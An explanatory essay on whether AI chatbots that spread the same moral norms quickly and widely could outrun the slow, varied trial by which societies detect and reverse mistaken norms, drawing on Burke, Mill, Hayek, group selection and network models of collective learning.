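# Whether AI-accelerated moral change outruns society's slow error correction

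## The argument and what it claims

A moral norm is a shared rule about how people ought to act, which a community upholds through approval and blame. When a change in norms turns out badly, a society needs a way to notice the mistake and reverse it. Edmund Burke in the eighteenth century and Friedrich Hayek in the twentieth thought that societies do both mostly without a plan. Communities live under different rules for generations, and the results show which rules were bad.

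A newer argument applies this view to artificial intelligence. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude talks with a very large number of people at once. If such chatbots quickly spread the same new norms everywhere, society may lose the time and variety that slow correction needs.

A closely related argument appears in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how the steady adoption of AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state. The paper argues that societies have built up resistance to dangerous ideologies through experience, much as a body builds up antibodies. If AI speeds up the creation and testing of new ideas, harmful ones could arrive faster than people learn to recognise them. The paper's possible examples include conspiracy theories and "more absolutist moral frameworks". It argues that the danger would remain even if AI systems only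 gave people what appealed to them. The argument is based on the theory of cultural evolution, and the paper offers no measurements to support it.

### The premises

In numbered steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can tell in advance which new norms are sound.
2. Trial reveals mistaken norms only if some groups do otherwise and there is time to compare.
3. AI systems spread norms faster and more uniformly than earlier channels did.
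4. AI systems do not speed up detection and reversal to match.
5. Therefore mistaken norms will be more widespread before anyone catches them.

Premise 1 is mainly philosophical, since it concerns what people can know about a norm before anyone has lived under it. As worded it is too strong, because people can reject a norm that requires parents to abandon every second child without trying it first. The argument needs only the weaker claim that foresight misses important effects of many norms that people seriously propose, and history gives that claim some support. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, discuss the spread of cheap, effective contraception. By one estimate it cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%, and the taboo on sex outside marriage faded. Some people who adopted the new norm had children anyway, because their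 contraception failed or they used none, and as an unanticipated result the stigma on birth outside marriage weakened too.

Church Life Journal's *The Medieval Sources of the West's Peculiar Psychology and Particular Prosperity* quotes with approval the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's broader claim that there is no evidence that people designed their inherited institutions "or even understand what they do". This gives premise 1 only limited support, because ancestors who could not explain their marriage customs had no statistics or social science, and their ignorance does not settle how well people can foresee effects today.

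Premise 2 raises both a philosophical question about what counts as a test of a norm and a historical question about whether societies have in fact learned by watching their neighbours. The word "only" in the premise is questionable. A wife whose husband beats her, in a society that allows it, can say that it hurts without pointing to another society where husbands do not. Her testimony is an error signal, meaning evidence that a norm is mistaken. *Gradual Disempowerment* also notes that culture, unlike natural selection, is reflective, in that people deliberately steer it through criticism and education. A defender of premise 2 therefore has to explain what comparison adds. The best answer is probably that it helps with slow and diffuse harms, where a sufferer cannot easily tell whether the trouble came from the norm or from something else that changed in the same years.

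The remaining two premises are empirical. Premise 3 concerns the reach and sameness of AI influence, and premise 4 compares two speeds. Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on that comparison. Call the speed at which a norm spreads its adoption rate, *r*, and the time from first adoption to the first usable error signal its detection delay. Suppose that 1% of a population holds a mistaken norm at the start and that the norm spreads along a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that serves as the standard simple model of contagion. After *t* years the share of people who hold it is

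p(t) = 1 / (1 + 99e^(−rt))

With an adoption rate of 0.2 a year and a detection delay of 20 years, 36% of people hold the norm when the signal arrives. If the adoption rate doubles and the delay stays the same, 97% do. If the adoption rate doubles and the delay halves, the share is 36% again, because it depends only on the product of the two. People will also have lived with the mistake for half as long. The numbers are invented, but it holds in general that faster spread alone does not establish the conclusion. Someone who thinks AI will expose moral mistakes sooner can accept the first three premises and still reject step 5.

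The second half of premise 4 is that reversing a norm may take far longer than noticing the problem with it. People have to abandon both the norm and the laws and institutions they have built on it, and this may be particularly slow once nearly everyone has arranged their lives around the norm.

### What "mistaken" could mean

A norm can be a moral error in at least three senses: it may do harm that its own adherents would recognise, undermine the society that holds it, or be wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. The norm that adults deserve no blame for choosing not to have children can be judged in each of these senses.

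Suppose first that many people who live by this norm reach old age lonely and say they wish someone had pressed them harder to start a family. By their own standards, they have been harmed. The signal is their testimony, which comes some forty years after the choice, and a neighbouring community that kept the older expectation provides a comparison. Every premise applies to this case. However, *Gradual Disempowerment* points out in a note that culture shapes what people want as well as serving it. Many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. A society that fully absorbs the new norm might stop regarding a childless old age as a loss. The complaints would then fade, and an observer could not easily tell whether the harm had ended or people had only stopped calling it harm.

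Suppose nobody regrets anything, but births fall and the population shrinks. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, treats falling fertility roughly this way, as one apparent consequence of norms drifting away from what keeps a society going. He calls the drift plausible, "though not obviously" real. A norm can be an error in this second sense even if no adherent feels harmed, and the error can disappear without any of them changing their mind. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this used to happen. Practices that badly weakened a community tended to vanish when that community lost out to others. This corrective is brutal because it works by letting a society fail, and it depends on other societies carrying on under different norms. The main danger in this version of the argument is therefore uniformity, since no such societies remain if all of them have adopted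 the same norm.

In the third sense, neither regret nor population settles the matter. A religious believer may hold that couples have a duty to raise children even if they are happy without them, and a liberal may hold that blaming the childless is wrong even if the population halves. The results of trying a norm are not direct evidence for or against either view. They become relevant only if we add a premise missing from the list above, that norms which satisfy people, or which last, are more likely to be right. Without that premise the argument no longer supports caution, because an old norm could have survived for a thousand years and been wrong the whole time. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that many ideologies in history were good at preserving themselves and bad for human well-being.

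The evidence therefore has to match the sense being used. Birth rates are evidence about whether a society will last, but they provide little evidence about whether its members are content. Knowing whether a society will last or whether its members are content doesn't show what people owe to the unborn. Danaher and Sætra avoid the third sense. They study changes in social morality, meaning the beliefs and habits that people have, and take no position on whether the moral truth changes.

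### Speed and uniformity

Premise 3 combines a claim about speed with a claim about variation, meaning the differences in norms between groups living at the same time. Either can be true without the other. A norm can spread through one city in a year while the next city ignores it. If the norm is a mistake, it affects many people in the first city, but people can still see from the second what life without it is like. A norm can also spread across the whole world over two centuries. People then have plenty of time to notice trouble, but by the end no variation is left. They can still compare the present with the past, but so much else will have changed that they will struggle to tell what the norm did.

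Speed therefore leaves less of the "time to compare" that premise 2 requires, and uniformity leaves fewer groups that "do otherwise". Uniformity also produces correlated error, in which many people or systems make the same mistake because they share a source.

Hanson also keeps the variables separate. He writes that the world's cultures now drift faster, face much weaker selection and have much less variety than they did some centuries ago. These changes came before chatbots, which matters for premise 3 because AI would be joining a world that has already lost much of its variety. In a future society of digital minds (human-level AI or emulated brains), he imagines stronger selection, about the same drift relative to a much faster pace of life, and variety that could go either way. This speculation is about something more exotic than chatbot advice, but it shows that one can expect rapid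 change without expecting sameness.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. It uses evolutionary game theory to compare people who let AI substitute for their own efforts with people who use it as a complement. Substituters reduce cultural variance more, but selection between individuals favours them. Complementers maintain the variance that a group needs for exploration, and selection between groups can favour them when group boundaries are strong. The model is about culture in general, not moral norms specifically, but by its logic the amount of variety that survives depends heavily on how separate groups remain, whatever the pace of adoption.

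*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared leading models' responses to 116 short moral scenarios with those of a representative American sample. Most models leaned in the same direction, giving more weight than the Americans did to care and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. But the models also differed systematically from one developer to another.

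### How technology changes morals

The idea that technology can change morality is much older than AI, and Danaher and Sætra group the ways it happens into six mechanisms. Technology can add options, as the mechanical ventilator did by letting doctors keep a body alive after the brain had stopped, which raised new questions about organ donation and led to a new definition of death. It can change the downsides of a decision, as contraception did. It can create new relationships, with distant strangers or with machines. It can change what people expect of each other within a relationship, as constant access to email created a duty to reply promptly. It can shift power, as when American car buyers began to compare prices online and salespeople dropped some of their sharper tactics. It can change perception, as when ultrasound images presented the fetus to parents as a separate being and a possible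 patient.

Three of these apply most directly to conversational AI. It makes decisions easier by offering advice at any hour for almost no money. It offers a new kind of relationship partner, a case that Danaher and Sætra discuss. It also changes how people see a problem by giving them information and ways to frame it. The other three apply more loosely, although a company that decides how a chatbot answers moral questions gains some power over the people who ask them.

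Unlike a ventilator, a chatbot can also put moral judgments into words and address them to a particular person about that person's situation. Premise 3 rests largely on this ability. In two experiments in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), users' moral leanings moved toward the principles built into the model. AI may also affect culture in other ways. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports the view of Brinkmann and colleagues that intelligent machines are changing all three basic processes of cultural evolution together: how new variants arise, how people pass them on, and which ones survive.

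Danaher and Sætra suggest, as a hypothesis worth exploring, that technology tends to lower the immediate costs of a choice while raising its later ones. The benefits of petrol-driven transport, for instance, were obvious at once, but the damage to air and climate was not. If norms follow that pattern, people would adopt them for their early benefits and detect the error only when the later harms appeared, which would support the argument. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), however, conclude from four historical cases in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* that technology can stabilise a moral system as well as unsettle it, and can reveal morally important facts as well as hide them. AI could thus slow moral change, contrary to premise 3, or shorten the detection delay, contrary to premise 4.

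### How a chatbot gets its moral defaults

Developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In the process, it picks up the many ways people talk about right and wrong. Developers then train it further, on examples of good replies and ratings of replies, to steer its answers toward the conduct they want.

Some developers publish a description of that conduct. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution* plays a direct part in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains a similar document and defines a default as the model's "best guess" when neither the user nor the business deploying the model has stated a preference. A moral default is therefore the moral stance an AI system takes when the user has not asked for a particular one.

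Defaults can avoid moralising. Claude, for example, gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, and a business that builds on the model can switch this off, say for debate practice. Developers also do not fully control their models' defaults. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that contradicts its document, so some defaults may be unintended. It also accepts that ethical questions often have no single answer on which everyone can agree. Any default will therefore suit some users' moral traditions better than others'. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes this criticism of Anthropic, whose users around the world disagree about how much weight to give family and community relative to individual autonomy. Anthropic concedes that its framework is "not fully neutral".

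Anthropic's document also explains why defaults matter more than one adviser's opinions. Because so many people send Claude similar messages, its answers work more like policies than individual choices, and the company recommends imagining a thousand different users behind the same message. A mistaken default can easily produce correlated errors because it reaches everyone who asks, not just the people who visit a particular priest or counsellor. Anthropic says that a model nudging users toward its own views could have an "outsized effect on society", and it wants to avoid homogenising views.

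Developers do revise these documents. OpenAI usually writes its specification zero to three months ahead of its models' current behavior. Anthropic expects that parts of its own document may look "deeply wrong" in retrospect, and says it will revise the text as its understanding improves. A company can therefore withdraw a bad default much faster than a society usually abandons a norm. But this changes only the model, while people keep the beliefs they formed from the earlier advice, and any laws they passed in the meantime stay in force until someone repeals them.

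## How gradual, decentralised trial tests norms

The argument about AI depends on people being able to learn whether a norm is good by living under it. Hayek gave the fullest account of how this could happen without anyone organising the test. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argues that market civilisation grew out of "largely moral practices" whose value their followers usually failed to understand, and that these practices spread because the groups that happened to follow them gained in population and wealth.

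### The steps

The process begins when some people break a rule that everyone around them follows, whether on purpose, out of ignorance or because of a quarrel. Caldwell (2000) notes in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution* that accidents matter a good deal to Hayek because they let people try ways of living that nobody would have planned. A group that starts to allow interest on loans, for example, then becomes richer or poorer than it would otherwise have been, though few of its members could say how much of the difference came from the new rule.

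After that the rule spreads or dies out. Neighbours may see that the group is doing well and copy its rule. The group may also grow by raising more children, attracting newcomers or conquering others, so that more people live under the rule without anyone having been persuaded to adopt it. If the rule does damage, the group drops it or shrinks.

Parents then teach the surviving rule to their children as the way things are done, but the children do not learn about the failures that eliminated the alternatives. The rule contains knowledge that nobody can state, because past results determined which rule survived and no living person knows what those results were.

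The emphasis on slowness comes mainly from Burke. Hayek did not think this process was especially slow. He expected cultural evolution to run much faster than genetic evolution, because people can learn rules from strangers as well as from their parents, and can pass on what they learned during their own lives.

### An example: property

Hayek's main example is what he called several property, meaning ownership divided among many people, together with the rules of honesty, contract and trade that go with it. A farmer in an early settlement might have a full granary and a hungry neighbour. Hayek thought small bands had lived by solidarity among themselves and hostility toward strangers, and by that older morality the farmer should share. The new rule lets him keep the grain and sell it to a stranger. His neighbours may well hate the rule, as Hayek expected, because it goes against their instincts.

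The farmer might say that nobody may take his grain because theft angers the gods. He can also see that theft hurts the person robbed, but he cannot see the effect of the rule that Hayek considers most important. When owners trade freely, large numbers of strangers can learn from prices where their work is most wanted, and Hayek claims they have no other known way to find out.

The farmer's religious reason may have been necessary. Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, quotes Hayek's view that customs whose benefits people could not see were likely to last only if a strong belief, often a magical one, kept people following them long enough. Meanwhile, the settlement grows richer and larger, and its neighbours copy it or are outnumbered. If this is how such rules arose, a reformer who proves that the gods do not exist has not shown that the rule against theft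 is useless.

The story is a conjecture about prehistory, however, and it fits the record badly. Steele, in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection* (1987), points out that private property, trade, contract and courts seem to be as prominent in most "primitive" societies as in industrial ones. Fieldworkers have never found anything like Hayek's original band. Sumer, as far as anyone knows the first great civilisation, already had many of the features Hayek admired, and some later empires had fewer of them. If nearly every known society has had some form of property, nobody can compare societies with and without it. The example shows how a rule could have benefits its followers do not see, but it is poor evidence that competition between groups established the rule.

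### Where Burke, Mill and Hayek differ

Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) defends inherited institutions against people who wanted to rebuild a state from first principles. He argues mainly that each person's own stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on accumulated experience, "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He also distrusts early results, because moral causes often take a long time to produce their real effects. A change that hurts at first may turn out to be excellent, and an attractive scheme may end in disgrace.

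Burke therefore advised waiting. He would not congratulate the French on their liberty until he knew how it had combined with public order, the collection of revenue, morality and religion. He also wrote that if the French experiment was a plague, England should set up the strictest quarantine against it. Inheritance as he understood it still left room for improvement, provided that people built on models that had already proved useful.

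This has two weaknesses as a test of norms. Burke cherished inherited opinions more the longer they had lasted and the more widely people held them. But wide agreement adds evidence only if different groups reached it separately. If they all took an opinion from the same church or empire, there has been only one trial, and their errors are correlated. Burke also tends to presume what a trial is supposed to find out. He admits it is hard to say how much of Europe's prosperity before the Revolution was due to its old manners and opinions, but says we must presume their effect was good on the whole. He even thought there were no discoveries left to make in morality, a belief that gives people little reason to try new norms.

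In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill calls for "different experiments of living", so that people can find out in practice what different ways of life are worth. Mill accepts that customs are evidence of what earlier generations learned, but he gives three reasons for deferring to them less than Burke did. Earlier generations may have had too narrow an experience, or misread it. They may have been right about most people but wrong about an unusual person. And someone who follows even a good custom merely because it is the custom gets no practice in judging. This matters for error correction, because people who have never had to judge a custom will probably be slow to notice when it stops working.

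Mill thought that only a few people's experiments in living would improve on established practice, and that it would take time to see which of these deserved to become customs. He limited the harm from failure by defending experiments in matters that mainly concern the experimenter, who acts "at his own cost". This defence leaves out a large part of morality. Parents who try a new way of raising children and legislatures that rewrite marriage law are experimenting on other people.

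Mill also came close to the modern worry about AI and uniformity. He feared a society that would allow any amount of change "provided all change together", as happens with fashions in dress. He argued that a real gain in beauty or convenience would not strike the whole world at one moment and lose its appeal for everyone at another. When everyone changes at once, they are probably following each other. This is a good rule of thumb, but new facts can also reach everyone at the same time. If researchers find that a common medicine harms unborn children, doctors everywhere have the same reason to stop prescribing it at once. Such cases are probably rarer with moral norms, whose effects tend to appear late and unevenly.

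Hayek wanted competition between rules but doubted that anyone could redesign the fundamental ones. In *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, the postscript to his 1960 book, he places himself as far from true conservatism as from socialism. The philosopher Edward Feser nevertheless thinks Hayek sided with conservatives on moral questions. Feser's *Hayek on Tradition* (2003) separates two processes in Hayek's theory. People within a society gradually work out what their rules imply and repair conflicts between them, as common-law judges do, while whole systems of rules compete between societies. On this reading, a society may properly change a rule when it turns out to conflict with a more fundamental one the society already accepts.

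Hayek recognised that a gradual process can be poor at reversing itself, and he left room for deliberate correction. His *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s, explains why law that has grown up case by case needs legislation to correct it. In a passage that Whitman quotes, Hayek says that case law is in some respects a one-way street, and that judges who have gone a long way down it often cannot turn back, even when the results are clearly bad.

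Feser's distinction is difficult to apply. He counts the abolition of slavery as a development from within because it extended Western ideas of liberty and self-ownership. He counts the sexual revolution as an attempt to overthrow traditional rules wholesale. But slaveholders also appealed to a fundamental rule, the one that protects property, and defenders of the sexual revolution can say that they extended an old principle of consent. Applying the distinction requires first deciding which rule is fundamental, and the two sides usually disagree about that.

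A traditionalist who worries about AI takes the demand for time from Burke and the demand for variety from Mill, and the two are hard to reconcile. Mill would presumably have welcomed a chatbot that encouraged people to try unusual lives, as long as it did not encourage them all to try the same one, but Burke would have disliked the advice whether or not it varied.

### Growth is not justice

Hayek's process favours norms that increase a group's population and wealth, and an unjust norm can do both. Suppose two neighbouring peoples farm similar land, and one forces girls to marry very young. That group may well have more children, and after three centuries most of the region may live under its rule, however miserable the wives are.

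Steele makes this objection forcefully. A culture's rapid growth shows only that it allowed rapid growth under past conditions, and its conquests show only that it was reasonably good at war. Neither is a reliable sign of what people value in a civilisation. For much of history, cities grew more slowly than the countryside around them, and many maintained their populations only because country people moved in. Conquest often fails even to spread the conquerors' customs. For example, the grandchildren of the Scandinavians who conquered Normandy spoke only French.

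How serious this is depends on the kind of moral error. Growth is most informative about whether a norm undermines the society that holds it. Migration and copying can also reflect harm that people recognise in their own lives, because people tend to leave places where they suffer and rarely want to imitate them. But a wife who is forbidden to travel cannot leave, and a visitor who admires her city's markets may never meet her. None of these routes measures whether a norm is wrong independently of what anyone thinks.

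Hayek denied that what survives is therefore good. In a passage Whitman quotes, he says that winning traditions are no more "necessarily 'good'" than cockroaches, which have also lasted a long time. He also didn't think that evolved rules always help the population that follows them to survive and grow. As early as 1960 he wrote that a nation may destroy itself by its moral beliefs, and he held that evolved rules remain open to criticism.

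Cato Unbound's *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009) sets out a dilemma that this denial creates for Hayek, which his critic Timothy Sandefur had raised. Unless Hayek holds that whatever evolves is good, his later evolutionary theory gives him no grounds for criticising institutions that people have designed. But Hayek has other grounds, as Whitman had pointed out in a 1998 article. Hayek's case against socialism also relies on economics, and his case against redesigning a whole society relies on how little anyone can know about a society that has never existed.

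Critics often call Hayek's theory Panglossian, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes he lives in the best of all possible worlds. In *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist* (2002), Denis argues that the passages Whitman quotes confirm the charge when read in context. He connects Hayek's preference for leaving markets alone to what he considers a mistaken theory of group selection. Whitman published a rejoinder, and Denis responded to that as well. The quotations establish what Hayek meant to claim but, as Whitman concedes, they cannot establish what the theory implies.

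### Why bad rules last

Whitman adds an argument from biology. Selection would reliably produce the best result only with unlimited time and a stable environment, and it has neither. The human appendix has outlived whatever use it had, and a norm can likewise outlive the conditions that made it useful. Good variants can also disappear by accident. One species of gannet lays a single egg although it could raise two chicks, perhaps because the few birds that once laid two happened to lose their young. Similarly, a small community with an unusually good norm can die out in an epidemic unrelated to the norm.

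Bad rules can also survive because they are bundled with good ones. A religion may combine useful rules of conduct with false beliefs about nature, and Hayek observed that governments that made trade secure later interfered with it. Chance matters more when groups are fewer and larger. Whitman notes that if the whole world counts as one community, its norms could drift dramatically, which is similar to Hanson's worry about cultural drift.

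The economist Viktor Vanberg, whose criticism Whitman discusses, points to rules that are worth following only if other people follow them. Once such a rule is in place, a gradual process may never replace it with a better one. Duelling is an example. Where every gentleman duels, a man who declines a challenge loses his reputation, but where most men decline he loses nothing. Let *q* be the share of people who follow a new rule. Suppose that following it is worth 2*q* to each of them, while following the old rule is worth 1 − *q*. The new rule is twice as good if everyone follows it, but it beats the old one only when

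2q > 1 − q, that is, when q > 1/3

Until a third of the population has switched, everyone who tries the new rule does worse than neighbours who keep the old one. Onlookers conclude that the gradual trial has failed and reject the new rule, even though it is the better one.

Small trials are safe because they involve few people, but for the same reason they can miss the benefits of a norm that works only on a large scale. This is a real problem for the traditionalist. A quick change across a whole society could reveal those benefits, and so could a separate community where most people switched together. Whitman accepts that evolutionary arguments alone cannot justify Hayek's preference for gradual change as a universal rule. He adds that people who can imagine a better system may still not know enough to build it.

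Carl Menger, an economist Hayek regarded as a forerunner, had less respect for evolved rules. Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* reports his view that the common law had often harmed the common good and that legislation had often improved it. Menger judged laws by their usefulness and did not approve of an institution merely because it had developed without a plan.

### The dispute over group selection

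Hayek is describing group selection when he says that a practice spreads because it helps a group prevail over others. Caldwell lists two common objections: that biologists had discredited the idea, and that it seems inconsistent with Hayek's methodological individualism, the principle that one should explain social outcomes through the choices and actions of individuals.

A burdensome rule can spread through a population even if, within each group, people who break it do better than those who keep it. Suppose two villages have 100 people each, and 80 people keep the rule in the first and 20 in the second, which is half of the total. A generation later, the first village has doubled to 200 people, of whom 150 keep the rule, while the second still has 100, of whom 15 keep it. Because rule-breakers did better in both villages, the share of people keeping the rule has fallen from 80% to 75%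 in the first and from 20% to 15% in the second. Yet 165 of the 300 people now keep it, or 55%, because the village where the rule is more common grew faster.

The effect lasts only as long as the villages stay different. If people mix freely, both villages soon have the same share of cheats, neither grows faster, and the rule declines everywhere. The model of AI substitution described earlier depended on strong group boundaries for much the same reason.

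Steele argues that recorded history does not offer the many separate groups with rigid rules that Hayek's process needs. There was one England, rather than thousands competing until only the best-governed was left, and its government changed as politicians improvised, factions fought and wars went well or badly.

Imitation can spread a rule without this kind of competition, but Steele points out that it reintroduces conscious judgment, because people who copy a successful neighbour have to decide which of the neighbour's practices made the difference. The Japanese picked out particular European practices and benefited from adopting them, while members of the Pacific cargo cults chose what to copy from Westerners based on a mistaken theory of why Westerners were rich. Hayek wanted to use his account of evolution to show that people should rely less on reason in policy, but that argument fails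 if the process depends on people reasoning well.

The biological objection is weaker than it was. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, introducing an interview with the economist Samuel Bowles, recalls that group selection was a heresy when Hayek wrote and says that research on it has since advanced a great deal. He thinks the newer work points to a middle road between free markets and central planning, and does not support Hayek's view that economies do best without regulation.

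For moral norms today, Steele's point about imitation is probably the more important one. Few modern communities are isolated enough for differences in growth to have much effect on which norms survive, so norms spread mainly because people notice what others do, judge the results and copy them. The test can therefore be no better than those people's judgment. AI can affect that judgment as well as spread norms. If many people ask the same chatbot whether a norm has worked in another community, its answer can influence their conclusions.

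### What is left of the claim

The claim that survives these objections is modest. A norm's long survival is evidence in its favour only to the extent that bad norms are more likely to disappear. Suppose that half of all new norms are sound and half would seriously damage the society that adopts them. A sound norm has a 90% chance of lasting two centuries. Where societies compete strongly, a damaging norm has a 30% chance. The probability that a norm which has lasted is sound is then

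(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If competition is weak and damaging norms have an 80% chance of lasting, the figure falls to only 53%. The same formula applies to justice. If half of new norms are unjust and unjust norms last as well as just ones, an old norm has a 50% chance of being just, however old it is.

A norm's survival is therefore the strongest evidence in its favour when communities had real alternatives, when conditions have not changed much since, and when the people it burdened could complain or leave. It is then sensible to find out what an old norm does before abolishing it, and to prefer changes that people can undo. Mill could have agreed, since he called custom "presumptive evidence", and so can Feser, who starts from a presumption in favour of tradition but accepts that it can sometimes be overridden. Survival creates only a weak presumption, and clear testimony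 that a norm hurts people can outweigh it.

A new norm has no record of survival, whether or not AI spread it. Fast, uniform adoption could remove the chance to build that record while some communities still live differently.

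## Why variety between groups helps reveal mistakes

When neighbouring communities live by different norms, each has alternatives to copy. A community that gives up a good norm can readopt it by copying a neighbour that kept it. The neighbour also serves as a comparison group, since its people live under a different norm in otherwise similar conditions. Without such a comparison, it is hard to trace a harm to the norm that caused it.

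The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo Basin, show how a population can know of more alternatives than any one member does. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, they use 32 medicinal plants, but researchers found no individual who knew them all. The review suggests that partial ties between camps preserve different solutions, which people can later combine. With too few ties, people never get to combine them, and with too many, everyone soon knows the same things. Communities can also combine norms, up to a point. For example, a community could borrow its way of settling quarrels from one neighbour and its way of caring for the old from another.

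### The comparison group

Suppose parents in one region come to blame anyone who lets a young child play outdoors alone. Over the next fifteen years, the share of teenagers there with serious anxiety rises from 10% to 18%. In a neighboring region, where young children still play outdoors alone, it rises from 10% to 16%. If the regions are otherwise alike, the new norm accounts for about 2 of the 8 points. Something that affected both regions, such as a recession or a new kind of phone, accounts for the other 6. If both regions had adopted the norm in the same year, an observer would have seen the 8-point rise but couldn't have told how much of it the norm caused.

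Comparisons between regions with and without a norm are always rough, because the regions also differ in other ways. But they don't require any region to reject the norm permanently. If one region adopts it ten years after another, the two can be compared over those ten years, which can provide usable evidence even if every region eventually adopts the norm. That evidence is lost when everyone adopts it at nearly the same time, so speed and uniformity do more damage together than either does alone.

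Evidence about an option can also stop arriving because nobody uses it. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* describes four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both get slightly discouraging results. When the four share their data, even the most hopeful researcher's estimate drops to 0.46. All of them go back to the familiar treatment, and since nobody is testing the new one, they get no new evidence that could change their minds. If the most hopeful researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have stayed above 0.5 and she would have tried the new treatment again. The chance that both get such misleading results is 16%.

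The researchers can get permanently stuck with the worse treatment only if it is the old one. If the new treatment is worse, Zollman finds, the group always returns to the old one, because everybody knows exactly how well the old one works. The example therefore fits a traditionalist's worry about bad new norms only if people no longer know how the old norm worked, or if conditions change so much that its record is no longer a guide. Both are plausible when a norm has been gone for two generations, because by then nobody alive has raised a family under it and the economy it suited may be gone too.

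### The diversity prediction theorem

A piece of arithmetic makes the value of differing opinions exact. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper that models how people's values change when everyone has an AI assistant, take it from the social scientist Scott Page. It concerns a group whose members each guess a number and whose collective guess is the average:

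collective squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance of the guesses from the collective guess. If the truth is 10 and three people guess 6, 10 and 17, the collective guess is 11 and its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 0 and 49, which average 21.67. The guesses lie 5, 1 and 6 away from 11, so diversity is (25 + 1 + 36) / 3 = 20.67. Subtracting this from the average individual error of 21.67 leaves 1, the collective squared error, as the theorem requires.

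The theorem holds for any set of guesses, so it does not imply that adding diversity will help. If all three people had guessed 11, the collective error would also have been 1, with no diversity. The varied group was accurate because its members erred in opposite directions. Guesses of 14, 17 and 20 also vary, but they are all too high. Their average individual error is 55, their diversity is only 6, and the collective error is 49. It would still be 49 if everyone copied the person who guessed 17. Moral opinion in a slaveholding society might well be similar, with people disagreeing about how harshly to treat slaves and nearly all of them wrong in the same direction.

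Every term in the theorem except diversity is defined relative to a true value. The question of how many people will regret having had no children has such a value. The theorem applies to the question of what people owe to the unborn only if that question has a correct answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Otherwise, only the diversity term is defined, and it measures how much people disagree. Even when there is a correct answer, a society often cannot adopt the average of people's views, because a choice such as whether to permit a marriage has no midpoint, as a choice between two tax rates does.

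### When slower groups find better answers

Alternatives are useful only if a group doesn't discard them too soon. Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, simulate people who work on a complex problem and imitate whoever is doing better. When news of good solutions spreads quickly to everyone, the group does better in the short run but worse in the long run, because everyone copies the best solution so far and nobody is left to find a better one.

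Zollman reaches a similar result without imitation. His simulated scientists share only data, and each revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. He compares a circle, in which each scientist hears from two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. The circle settles on the better treatment more often but takes much longer. Zollman also tested every possible network of six people. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. A run of bad luck does less harm in a sparse network because few people hear of it. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed course in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one.

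How far this applies to real communities depends on how hard the problem is. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the two treatments success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage fell below 2 percentage points once the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the circle always found it but took 1,977.

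Moral norms may often be hard problems in this sense. There are only about two hundred countries, one trial can take a generation, and the effects of a norm may be small compared with everything else that changes in that time. A few misleading early results could then lead everyone to the same wrong conclusion. But a norm that does large and obvious harm is an easy problem, and isolating groups from each other only delays their learning about the harm.

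Rosenstock and colleagues also think there are better remedies than talking less. A group can keep all its data and still avoid settling too early if some members stubbornly keep testing the unpopular option, or if everyone demands more evidence before deciding. They describe work by Holman and Bruner in which better-connected groups did better when some participants were not inquiring and only tried to win the others over. *The mix matters* adds that moving toward other people's views harms inquiry only when people pursue whatever already looks best to them. These results favour tolerating stubborn dissenters over cutting communities off from each other.

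Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Collaborative learning in networks* describes 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16, in which efficient networks beat inefficient ones even on a problem that should have favoured the inefficient ones. However, *Impact of network structure on collective learning* found that groups with inefficient networks won every trial in a data science competition.

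*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) suggests one way to reconcile such findings, though it relies on a model and does not show why these two experiments differed. In the model, people can pool different skills as well as copy each other. It compares several arrangements, including a fully connected group and a line of people who deal only with their immediate neighbours. Poorly connected groups do better than well-connected ones when people mostly copy, but worse when people mostly collaborate. If the same is true of moral questions, a chatbot's effect depends partly on whether people adopt its answers or argue with them.

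Connection can also help with one part of a problem and hurt with another. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, varied the networks of 16-person groups. Dense clustering, in which a person's contacts also know each other, led members to gather more diverse information but come up with less diverse theories. Tracing a harm to a norm takes both kinds of diversity. People have to hear that children in several towns are anxious, and some of them have to think of explanations the others have missed.

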